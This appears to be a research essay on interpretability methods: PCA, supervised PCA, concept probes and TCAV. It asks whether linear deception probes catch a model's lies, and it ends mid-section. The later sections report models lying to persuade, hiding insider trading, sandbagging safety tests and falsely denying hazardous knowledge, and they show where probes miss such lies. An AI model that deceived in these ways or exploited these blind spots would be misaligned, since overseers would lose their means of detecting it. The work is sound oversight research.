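In 1924 Fisher studied the effect of rainfall on wheat yields at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. The weather variables that might matter could easily outnumber the years of crop records. Analysts commonly plotted each variable against yield and kept the promising ones, but Cook relates that Fisher insisted the variables "must be chosen without reference to the actual crop record". The danger is presumably that some useless variables will look promising by chance, since about five in 100 will pass a test at the 5% level.

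Christensen points out in a reply to Cook's lecture that PCA follows Fisher's rule. Christensen had once objected to partial least squares, a rival method, because it breaks the rule, but concedes that statisticians also break it when they select variables for their relation to the outcome, as they routinely do.

Fisher's rule guards against finding relations that do not exist, but an analyst who follows it can still discard real ones. Cox worried about this in 1968 and saw no logical reason why the outcome should not depend on the component with the least variance. Mosteller and Tukey replied in 1977 that they wanted combinations of variables likely to pick up a relation with "some as yet unspecified y". They granted that a malicious person who knew their choice could invent an outcome to defeat it, but trusted nature to be, in Einstein's phrase, "tricky, but not downright mean".

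An analyst looking for unexpected features is in much the same position as Mosteller and Tukey, because the *y* that matters has not yet been specified. But their trust in nature is harder to justify for a deceptive feature, because training might favour features that inspectors tend to miss.

Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, answered them with four cases in which nature was mean.

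| What the researchers predicted | Variables | Low-variance components that mattered | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome in chemical engineering | 9 | eighth | 0.06% |
| Date of the monsoon's onset | 10 | tenth | under 1% |
| An economic outcome | 6 | fourth and fifth | 0.25% and 0.04% |
| Height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport | 3 | third | 0.4% |

The cloud-base example shows how this happens. The height of the cloud base depends on humidity, which is related to the difference between the air temperature and the dewpoint, the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water vapour. The two usually rise and fall together. If two measurements have equal variances and a correlation of *ρ*, their sum and difference have these shares of the total variance:

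sum: (1 + *ρ*)/2  difference: (1 − *ρ*)/2.

With a correlation of 0.99, the difference accounts for only 0.5% of the variance. At Cardiff, the last component was approximately this difference, and it was easily the best predictor.

A deceptive feature could have the same form. Suppose a model has one direction for whether a statement is true and another for whether the model is about to assert it. If the model is usually honest, the two will nearly always agree. Its lies will show up in the difference between them, which PCA will rank low.

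Cook cites further examples by Hadi and Ling from 1998. In the extreme case, only the last component contributes to the prediction. Such a case is easy to construct by setting the outcome equal to the last component.

These examples show that low-variance components can matter, but they don't show how often, because Jolliffe had searched for such cases. Jolliffe suspected that they were common and wanted analysts to consider each component's relation to the outcome. The disagreement has continued, and *A note on the variance in principal component regression* (van der Veen, 2023) argues against choosing components by the strength of that relation.

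### Why leading components often do predict

Despite these counterexamples, leading components often predict outcomes well. In *Comment*, another reply to Cook, Bing Li (2007) asked whether this could happen even if nature had no tendency to link outcomes to high-variance directions. Li simulated pairs of measurements, drawing their covariance matrix at random and their linear relation with the outcome independently of it. The first component correlated more strongly with the outcome than the second about 65% of the time, or 73.5% with another way of drawing the covariance matrix.

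*On Principal Components and Regression* (Artemiou and Li, 2009) proved more generally that, under these kinds of assumptions, a higher-ranking component is more likely than a lower-ranking one to have the stronger correlation with the outcome. *Principal Component Regression Revisited* (Ni, 2011) supported the result in a different way. *On principal components regression with Hilbertian predictors* (Jones and Artemiou, 2018) extended it to a broader class of relations, including some in which the outcome is a curved function of one combination of the measurements.

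A formula that Cook (2007), in *Rejoinder*, gives in response to Li explains the effect. Let the outcome be *y* = *β*·*x* plus noise of variance *σ*², and let component *j* have direction *v*ⱼ and variance *λ*ⱼ. The squared correlation between the outcome and the first component is then

*ρ*₁² = (*β*·*v*₁)²*λ*₁ / (*σ*² + Σⱼ(*β*·*v*ⱼ)²*λ*ⱼ).

The numerator multiplies how closely the relation lines up with the component by the component's variance. If *β* is chosen without regard to the components, no component has an advantage in alignment, so those with more variance tend to correlate more strongly with *y*. For example, if *y* were x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ in the toy case, each coordinate's squared correlation with *y* would equal its share of the variance.

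This tendency offers limited reassurance about language models. Li calls it modest and doesn't expect the first of *p* components to be the best predictor with a probability much above 1/*p*, which is about 0.02% for activations of 5,120 numbers. The theorem also assumes that the relation is independent of the covariance matrix, but training a network shapes both the activations and the weights applied to them.

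Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network, trained on an easy question and a hard one, in which variance is misleading. The network's leading principal components separated the inputs by the easy feature and showed little sign of the hard one. When the researchers compared its activations with those of networks trained on only one of the questions, the activations appeared very similar to those of the easy-question networks and very different from those of the hard-question networks.

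Cook also shows that a strong correlation can conceal a loss. The variance in *y* that the first component leaves unexplained is

*σ*² + Σ(*β*·*v*ⱼ)²*λ*ⱼ, summed from *j* = 2,

which does not depend on *λ*₁. Suppose *y* = x₁ + x₄ in the toy case. The squared correlation between *y* and x₁ is 97.3%. If the variance of x₁ were 900 instead of 9, it would be 99.97%, but knowing x₁ would still tell us nothing about x₄. The score improves without any more of the unexpected feature being in the output.

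PCA is exactly the right method when the measurements consist of a part that changes with the outcome plus noise of equal variance in every direction. Under this model, which Cook considers, the leading components are the maximum-likelihood estimate of the directions that keep all the information about the outcome. Christensen asks how often such models are reasonable. The toy case violates the equal-noise condition because x₁ has a large variance and no connection with *y*.

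*Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (2009) treats Cox's doubt and PCA's dependence on units as the two standing objections to using PCA for prediction. Cook's rejoinder illustrates both with data on 22 design characteristics of 195 company logos and people's reactions to the logos. The first component was only weakly related to the combination of characteristics that best captured the reactions (*R*² = 0.11). Rescaling every characteristic to the same standard deviation raised *R*² to 0.60, but Cook warns that such rescaling will not always help.

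### Screening the variables before PCA

Unlike ordinary PCA, supervised PCA uses the outcome. The oldest version, by Bair and colleagues, departs from Fisher's advice by screening the variables by their relation to the outcome. Li and Nachtsheim (2007) set out its steps in *Comment*.

1. Score each variable by how strongly it predicts the outcome on its own. With the averages subtracted, a suitable score for variable *j* is *s*ⱼ = |*x*ⱼᵀ*y*| / ‖*x*ⱼ‖, which is proportional to its correlation with *y*.
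2. Keep only the variables whose score exceeds a threshold *θ*.
3. Run PCA on these variables and keep the first component or the first few.
4. Predict the outcome from those components.

Behind the method is a simple model in which one hidden quantity *U* influences both the outcome and the variables:

*y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*U* + noise,  *x*ⱼ = *α*₀ⱼ + *α*₁ⱼ*U* + noise.

Each variable is a poor measure of *U*, but a component that combines many of them can be a good one.

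*Semi-Supervised Methods to Predict Patient Survival from Gene Expression Data* (Bair and Tibshirani, 2004) tested this idea on data from 240 patients with diffuse large B-cell lymphoma. Patients with similar prognoses often respond very differently to the same treatment, possibly because they have different diseases at the molecular level. The data included the activity of 7,399 genes in each patient and how long the patient survived. Bair and Tibshirani developed their methods on 160 patients and tested them on the other 80.

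Dividing patients into two groups by the activity of all the genes, without using survival data, produced groups that did not differ significantly in survival (*p* = 0.416). The researchers then ranked the genes by how strongly they were related to survival in 160 of the patients, and grouped the other 80 using only the top 25 genes. These groups did differ significantly in survival (*p* = 0.0001). An earlier method that chose a subset of genes without using survival data also failed to find groups with different survival, so the improvement did not come just from using fewer genes.

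Using survival times alone also worked poorly. The researchers labelled patients as low-risk or high-risk according to whether they had survived longer than the median time, and a classifier trained on those labels had an error rate of about 40%. Survival is a noisy label for tumour type because patients with a milder disease may still die early. It was more useful for choosing which genes to examine.

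Supervised PCA kept 17 genes, and a combination of the first two components predicted survival in the 80 test patients (*p* = 0.002, *R*² = 0.113). In breast cancer, a version with five genes predicted the spread of the disease better than a published model with 70. Supervised PCA gave the best results on three of four cancer datasets.

This is the best evidence that a declared target can reveal something. The researchers declared only that survival mattered, and the patient groups came from the gene activity. Testing on separate patients also largely answers Fisher's concern about chance. But groups can differ in survival without being distinct diseases, and an *R*² of 0.113 leaves most of the variation in survival unexplained.

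One of their simulations used 100 artificial patients with 5,000 genes each. Fifty genes were more active in half the patients, who tended to live longer. Three other sets of genes were more active in patients chosen at random, regardless of survival. By the figures they give, the grouping related to survival adds a variance of 12.5, while the other three add 48, 25 and about 5. Methods that used both gene activity and survival were much better at recovering the survival-related groups than methods that used only one. But the other three groupings were also real, and screening for genes related to survival is designed to remove the genes that reveal them.

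Screening can even remove variables that matter to the outcome. Li and Nachtsheim note that it deletes a variable whose effect is purely quadratic, such as x₃ in the toy case. Ritchie and colleagues add that it may discard variables that predict the outcome only in combination. Cook calls the supervision "relatively weak" because the method doesn't use the outcome after screening.

### Maximising dependence on the labels

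In 2011 Barshan and colleagues proposed a version that uses the labels to choose the directions themselves. Let *z*ᵢ = *W*ᵀ*x*ᵢ be the position of input *i* along the chosen directions, and let *K*ᵢⱼ measure how similar the labels of inputs *i* and *j* are. The method chooses *W* to maximise

Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ (*z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ).

For a yes/no label, *K*ᵢⱼ can be 1 when the labels match and 0 when they differ. The sum is then large if inputs with the same label lie on the same side of the average. If every input has a different label, only the terms with *i* = *j* remain, and the sum becomes the total squared length of the *z*'s, which is what PCA maximises. PCA is therefore the special case in which the labels give no information about which inputs belong together.

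The sum estimates the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence between two quantities. Ritchie and colleagues explain that, with sufficiently flexible measures of similarity, the criterion is zero only when the two quantities are independent. The product *z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ is not flexible enough. With a yes/no label, it responds only to differences between the group averages, so in the toy case it finds x₂ and misses x₃, as sliced inverse regression does. A more flexible similarity between activations can detect x₃, but no similarity can detect x₄, because x₄ is independent of *y*.

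### Trading prediction against variance

Ritchie and colleagues put both aims into one formula. They choose *W*, together with the coefficients *β* of a prediction rule, to minimise

Σᵢ loss(*y*ᵢ, *β*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*x*ᵢ) + *λ*‖*X* − *XWW*ᵀ‖².

The loss is the error in predicting the label from the chosen directions, and the second term is PCA's reconstruction error. When *λ* is zero, only prediction error counts. As *λ* grows, the solution approaches that of ordinary PCA. The analyst can therefore state and vary the weight given to variance, although the researchers usually chose the value that predicted best on held-out data or estimated it from a statistical model.

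Their method usually predicted better than earlier kinds of supervised PCA. On data about residential buildings, with two directions allowed, the average squared error was 1.115 for ordinary PCA followed by regression, 0.684 for Barshan's method, 0.380 for a successor to Bair's and 0.070 for theirs. They could often reduce the prediction error considerably before losing much of the explained variance.

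An experiment with brain scans gives further evidence that a target can reveal a pattern that nobody had described in advance. For each of 863 people, the data contained 34,716 numbers describing how activity in pairs of brain areas rose and fell together. The target was a score for executive ability. The first three components were much the same with or without the target, and predictions from them had a correlation of 0.11 with the actual scores. Adding PCA's fourth component raised this to 0.13, whereas adding the supervised fourth component raised it to 0.33. Ordinary PCA needed about 100 components to predict the scores as well as four supervised ones. The supervised fourth component also didn't resemble the brain networks that researchers already recognised.

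The variance term in supervised PCA can also preserve an unexpected feature that does not help predict the target, if the feature's variance is high enough. When the researchers trained their method to distinguish photographs of shirts from those of dresses, one direction in the result tracked the brightness of the clothing, which varies a lot within both groups but does not separate them. A competing method that focused on separating the groups did not seem to capture such variation.

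### What happens to a rare feature unrelated to the target

The unexpected feature in the toy case has neither advantage. Its variance is low, and its correlation with *y* is zero. Give each coordinate a score that mixes the two criteria,

score = (1 − *w*) × share of variance + *w* × squared correlation with *y*,

where *w* runs from 0, which is PCA, to 1, which uses only the label. The squared correlation is 0.31 for x₂ and zero for the others.

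| Coordinate | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.9 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (topic) | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0 |
| x₂ (concept) | 0.089 | 0.200 | 0.290 | 0.312 |
| x₃ (concept) | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.009 | 0 |
| x₄ (unexpected) | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0 |

The concept coordinate x₂ overtakes the topic at a weight of about 0.7, but x₄ never ranks above any other coordinate under any weighting, because no other coordinate does worse on either criterion. At best it ties with x₁ and x₃ at zero. Ritchie and colleagues' formula also puts x₄ last. With two directions and any positive *λ* it keeps x₁ and x₂, with three it adds x₃, and it includes x₄ only when it keeps every coordinate.

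Given a large sample, Bair's screening keeps x₂ and drops the other three. PCA does less damage here because it only leaves x₄ over, and an analyst who computes all four components still has it at the bottom of the list. With 5,120 components, however, few analysts would read that far.

Screening may treat x₄ better if features don't have coordinates of their own, as in real activations. Suppose the network stores x₂ and x₄ in two mixed coordinates,

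*a* = (x₂ + x₄)/√2 and *b* = (x₂ − x₄)/√2.

Both coordinates pass the screening because both contain x₂ and are therefore correlated with *y*. PCA on the pair then returns x₂ as the first component and x₄ as the second, with 20% of the variance left after screening. The unexpected feature, x₄, survives because it happens to share coordinates with the declared concept and the second step ignores the label. If every coordinate contains some of x₂, screening may remove nothing, in which case x₄ is again the last component.

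The choice of data can change the ranking more dependably. The variance of x₄ is 25 times the fraction of inputs on which it is active. This feature ranks last when it is active on 1% of inputs, but it outranks x₂ and x₃ above 4% and the topic above 36%. An analyst who suspects what triggers the feature can therefore collect more inputs of that kind and find it with PCA. Otherwise, the analyst needs a different measure of importance, such as how far a direction's values depart from a bell curve.

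An analyst can also look at the reconstruction errors one input at a time. If PCA keeps three components of the toy case, the squared error is zero on 99% of inputs and 25 on the rest. The average is only 0.25, but sorting the inputs by error would bring every case of the unexpected feature to the top. In a language model, every input would have some error, so a rare feature would not stand out so clearly.

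## What a concept probe measures and what it leaves out

Principal component analysis gives the analyst a long ranked list of directions to interpret. With a concept probe, the analyst instead starts with one concept, supplies examples of it and gets a direction for that concept, even if that direction explains little of the variance.

### Building a probe

Suppose the analyst of the email model wants to know whether the model registers complaints. Building a probe takes four steps.

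1. Collect positive examples, which are emails that complain, and negative examples, which don't.
2. Run each email through the network and record an activation at one layer, either the last token's or the average over all tokens. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) repeats this at every layer to see where a concept appears.
3. Find a direction *w* that separates the two groups.
4. Test the probe on emails that played no part in step 3.

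The simplest choice of *w* is the difference of means, *w* = *m*₁ − *m*₀, where *m*₁ is the average activation of the positive examples and *m*₀ that of the negative ones. Sliced inverse regression with two slices gives the same direction, except that it also corrects for correlations among the coordinates. The other common choice is logistic regression, which treats the probability that activation *a* belongs to a complaint as

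*P*(*y* = 1 | *a*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*a* + *b*)))

and picks the *w* and *b* that make the actual labels most probable. Either way, the finished probe is cheap to run. The standard version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) only multiplies each token's activation by *w* and averages the results.

### Testing whether the direction affects the output

A probe detects a concept but doesn't show whether the concept influences the model's answer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added a test of this for image classifiers. To study stripes, they trained a linear classifier to separate photographs of striped things from random photographs. They called the direction at right angles to its boundary a concept activation vector, *v*. They then measured how the network's score for "zebra", *h*, changes when an activation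 moves slightly along *v*:

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*)·*v*.

Here ∇*h* lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive.

Even a random set of photographs yields a vector, so a single score is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues typically retrained the vector 500 times, each time against fresh random photographs, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. This test removed a false result that dots mattered for zebras.

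Kim et al. also tested TCAV in a case where they could find out the right answer. They trained networks on photographs with captions written on them, varying how often the caption was correct, and then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people tried to judge this reliance from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a classification, and were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

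In widely used image classifiers, the method linked the concept "female" to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. This is a discovery about the networks, but someone had to think of gender before collecting the photographs, and Kim and colleagues describe such results as confirming their suspicions.

### What counts as decodable

People use a successful probe to support three different claims: that the information can be decoded from the activations, that the model uses it, and that the direction represents the concept it is labeled with. High accuracy on held-out examples most directly supports the first claim, but it can be misleading even for that one.

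A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, even if the model does not represent the concept. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict these labels. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which word has which label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

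*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes this measure. The paper's own method scored 74% on random labels, which made it look unselective even though other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about a random task. An activation that identifies a word is enough to look up that word's random label.

Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to whatever shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes merely recognised how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from. It shuffled labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

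A probe can also detect something that training did not put there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion. They had not corrected for the many comparisons they made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same kind of mistake in interpretability. It passes 300 sentences from film reviews through the language model BERT with random weights, and still finds components that correlate with sentiment at the 5% significance level. A simple probe also predicts sentiment better than chance.

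A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, as the paper acknowledges. The correction would not help when a probe does far better than chance but no better than it would on a network with random weights. This can happen because random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a sentence containing "dreadful" still produces different activations from one containing "delightful".

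The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on *B* randomised copies of the network. If *k* of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network must beat every copy to reach the 5% level. In an ordinary trained BERT, probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes for the latitude and longitude of places passed in the final layers, even against copies that kept the trained model's word embeddings and randomised the layers above them.

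If the probe fails this test, its accuracy is not evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment, though BERT may still have learned something. The test is easy to run and should be routine, but it only checks whether training made the concept easier to decode.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Position*. If a probe predicts from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, we know that refusal is decodable there. But an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. To find out whether the activations themselves affect the refusal, the analyst has to change them.

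Models carry information they don't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained some models on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as tense, and others on tasks that did not. Probes found the property about equally well in both groups. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) separated the features that feed a probe from those that feed the model's output. Removing features that fed only the probe usually changed the probe's score but none of the model's answers.

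Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned removal into a general test. They repeatedly trained a linear probe on BERT's activations and deleted the directions it used, until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Before any removal, its accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
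|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, but BERT predicted words just as well after Elazar and colleagues removed that information. Across six properties, they found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and importance, though six is a small sample. The effect of removing information also depends on the task. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

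Removal has a weakness of its own, because it deletes everything the probe gives weight to, including features that have nothing to do with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can put weight on such a feature even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Four made-up examples show how:

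| Concept feature | Unrelated feature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | no |
| −3 | 1 | no |

In all four examples, the sign of the concept feature matches the label, and the unrelated feature averages zero in both groups. Kumar and colleagues consider probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression tends towards the same solution on perfectly separable data with enough training. A boundary based on the concept feature alone has a margin of 1. Weighting both features equally puts all four examples at a distance of 2/√2, or 1.41, so the max-margin probe weights the unrelated feature as heavily as the concept. A probe based on the difference of means gives the unrelated feature no weight here, so the fitting method can also determine which features a probe mixes.

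If a probe's direction also captures an unrelated feature that the model relies on, deleting the direction will hurt the model's performance, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that the model relied on the concept. A large drop in performance after deletion is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model uses the concept.

### Examples as a declared prior

The analyst's prior affects the probe only through the examples and their labels, not through the concept's name. If the complaints are all from customers and the other emails are all newsletters, the probe's direction may stand for anger, for customers or for the word "refund". Joshi and colleagues make the similar point that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can separate them.

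Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, note that naming a vector after its examples assumes that the name describes it completely and accurately. If a vector labelled "striped" also encodes red, the TCAV score for stripes includes the effect of redness, and an analyst can't tell this from the score. In their study of skin-cancer classification, the choice of negative examples also substantially affected a vector's meaning. Analysts usually think hard about what a concept is but may pay less attention to what they are contrasting it with.

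Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much an explanation depends on the labelled images used to produce it. They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts behind "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Of 123 neurons labelled with both collections, 60 got very different labels, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

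They also trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on both image collections. Most of the vectors detected their concepts well in the collection they came from. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two nearly unrelated vectors can both detect a concept because a space with many dimensions has many directions that separate images with the concept from images without it. The collections also differ in content, with dogs appearing in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

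Many of the concepts were also harder to learn than the scenes they were meant to explain. The median detection accuracy, adjusted for how common each category is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while shower and bathtub, two of its five most important concepts, scored 18.8% and 11.1%. A network that is much better at detecting bathrooms than bathtubs probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by their bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain, and example images similar to the network's training data. They admit that few suitable collections exist, and they tested each method on only one network.

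A longer list of concepts would cover more, but people struggle to use one. In one study, 125 participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had to check eight, and 57% when they had to check 32. Only 6% preferred explanations with 64 concepts. Any list short enough to read will omit most of what a large network represents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the list they used, so that readers can treat the restriction "as an assumption rather than a finding".

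### The toy case

In the toy case, the averages for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0 differ only along x₂, by 1.13. The difference of means therefore points along x₂ alone and misses x₃ and x₄, as sliced inverse regression did. Logistic regression on a large sample gives the same direction.

Now suppose x₄ is active only when *y* = 1. If it were still +5 half the time and −5 the other half, these values would cancel and the probe would ignore it. So let x₄ be +5 on 1% of all inputs, every one of them with *y* = 1, and zero otherwise. Its average when *y* = 1 is then 0.12, and the difference of means becomes

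*w* = (0, 1.13, 0, 0.12).

When x₄ is active, the score rises by as much as if x₂ had risen by half a standard deviation. With logistic regression, the weight on x₄ keeps growing until the analyst stops training or penalises large weights, because every input with x₄ = 5 has the label 1 and a larger weight always improves the fit.

The probe's score for the declared concept now also depends on the unexpected feature, x₄. This is hard to detect from accuracy, because even a very large weight on x₄ improves accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If x₄ later becomes active on inputs with *y* = 0, it will raise the concept's score there too.

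TCAV can make the mistake worse. Suppose the model's output depends only on x₄. After rescaling to length one, the difference-of-means vector has a component of 0.10 along x₄, so *S* is 0.10 on every input and the TCAV score is 100%. With enough examples, the result will also pass the test against random sets. The analyst will conclude that the declared concept always pushes the output up, although x₂ and x₃ have no effect on it. The score counts only the sign of *S*, so a small impurity in the vector can determine the whole result. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could also use the size of *S*, which would make this error easier to notice.

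### What a probe can rule out

Few methods outperform probes on a specific question. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. On a test of detecting hallucinations (invented facts) in answers to questions, a logistic probe on one layer of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 92.8% of the time. GPT-4o, a much larger model that judged the answers by reading them, was right 65.2% of the time. Stating the concept in advance has the advantage that anyone can repeat such a test with new examples and find out where the probe fails.

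The same study also found such a failure when researchers trained probes on answers to questions and then tested them on hallucinations in general. The logistic probe's accuracy fell to 71.0%, below the 76.8% Llama itself scored when asked to judge the text. A nonlinear method trained on the same examples scored 82.0%, so the logistic probe had missed some of the available information.

A probe can miss even the concept it was built to detect, so negative results need care. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from its activations while it was still reasoning. A linear probe reached 31.85% and a probe that could combine information from many tokens reached 87.98%, while a control trained on random labels did no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues wrote that a model cannot use information that a probe fails to find, but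 this holds only if the probe can read every form of the information that the model can. In the original toy case, an analyst who correctly suspected x₄ and labelled every input on which it was active would still learn nothing from a linear probe, because +5 and −5 cancel.

A negative result for one concept is even weaker evidence about other concepts. A linear probe reduces an activation to one number, *w*·*a*. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, an activation can move in any of 5,119 independent directions at right angles to *w* without changing that number. A hundred probes would still leave at least 5,020 dimensions unmeasured, and the analyst can add a probe only for a concept that somebody has already thought of.

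## Deception probes on unfamiliar kinds of deception

To train a probe for deception, an analyst needs examples of it, and usually collects simple lies that a model tells on request because they are easy to produce and label. People worry more about lies that a model tells without being asked, to hide a goal, an ability or something it knows. Several studies have trained probes on one kind of lie and tested them on others, so deception is a good practical test of what an analyst misses by deciding in advance what to look for.

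### Training on simple facts

Most later work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), each training pair uses the same factual statement twice, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal". One copy follows a system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, telling the model to "pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world". The other follows a prompt to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply and train a logistic regression to tell from the activations which prompt preceded it. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe trains on activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the word that makes the sentence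 true or false. It therefore has to rely on how the prompt changed the activations.

Researchers usually score such probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose three lies score 5, 4 and 1, and three honest replies score 3, 2 and 0. The lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest replies above lies.

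Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on situations quite unlike the facts it was trained on, including a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on a safety test (sandbagging). But it also flagged some honest replies as deceptive, and later users found that it often flagged fiction.

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks replies, but a working detector also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of lies in a role-play test while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

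### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built a broader test, Liars' Bench. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest replies, all written by the four models under test. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when it has no reason to lie. One of the benchmark's probes was trained on nearly the same pairs that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists that probe's scores for Llama 3.3 70B on six of the datasets.

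| Dataset | What the model lies about | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | itself, to persuade the user | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | facts, because the prompt encourages it | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | its use of inside information | 0.93 |
| Gender secret | knowing the user's gender | 0.45 |
| Harm pressure, choice | answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.41 |
| Harm pressure, knowledge report | whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.12 |

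In the last dataset, the model claims not to know the answers to questions it has shown it can answer, such as questions about biological weapons. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected these lies. A language model that read the transcripts could not detect them, because a true denial and a false one can have the same wording.

An AUC of 0.12 is so far below chance that the probe must have picked up a real difference between the lies and the honest replies, most likely in their wording. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Al Zami and colleagues point out that a rule that labels every such denial a lie, without reading any activations, has an AUC of 0.916. A probe that treated every denial as honest would therefore score 0.084.

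The choice of layer matters as well. The benchmark's probe reads layer 20 of 80. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way on the middle layer, its AUC on this dataset was 0.936, meaning that it usually scored lies above honest replies. But none of the 139 lies scored high enough to be caught at a threshold that flags 1% of replies in ordinary conversation.

Wrong labels may account for some of the weak results. On the multiple-choice dataset, an automated check by Cooney and colleagues contradicted the labels on 34% of the Llama replies marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. But random labelling errors would pull an AUC towards 0.5, so they would not explain a score of 0.12.

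*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found the same reversal in another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, after adding 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the training data. On denials of hazardous knowledge, its logistic probe scored 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a deeper one. The relevant information was available, because a probe trained on half of that dataset scored about 0.95 on the other half. This probe read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive.

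They also trained separate probes on each type of lie. At the early layer, exaggerations worked best for the convincing game, fabrications for the hazardous multiple-choice questions and omissions for denials of hazardous knowledge. The mixture of all three was never the best. They did not test these differences for statistical significance, but no type was consistently best, which is a problem for an analyst who must choose the training lies before seeing the real ones.

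### Matching the probe to the type of lie

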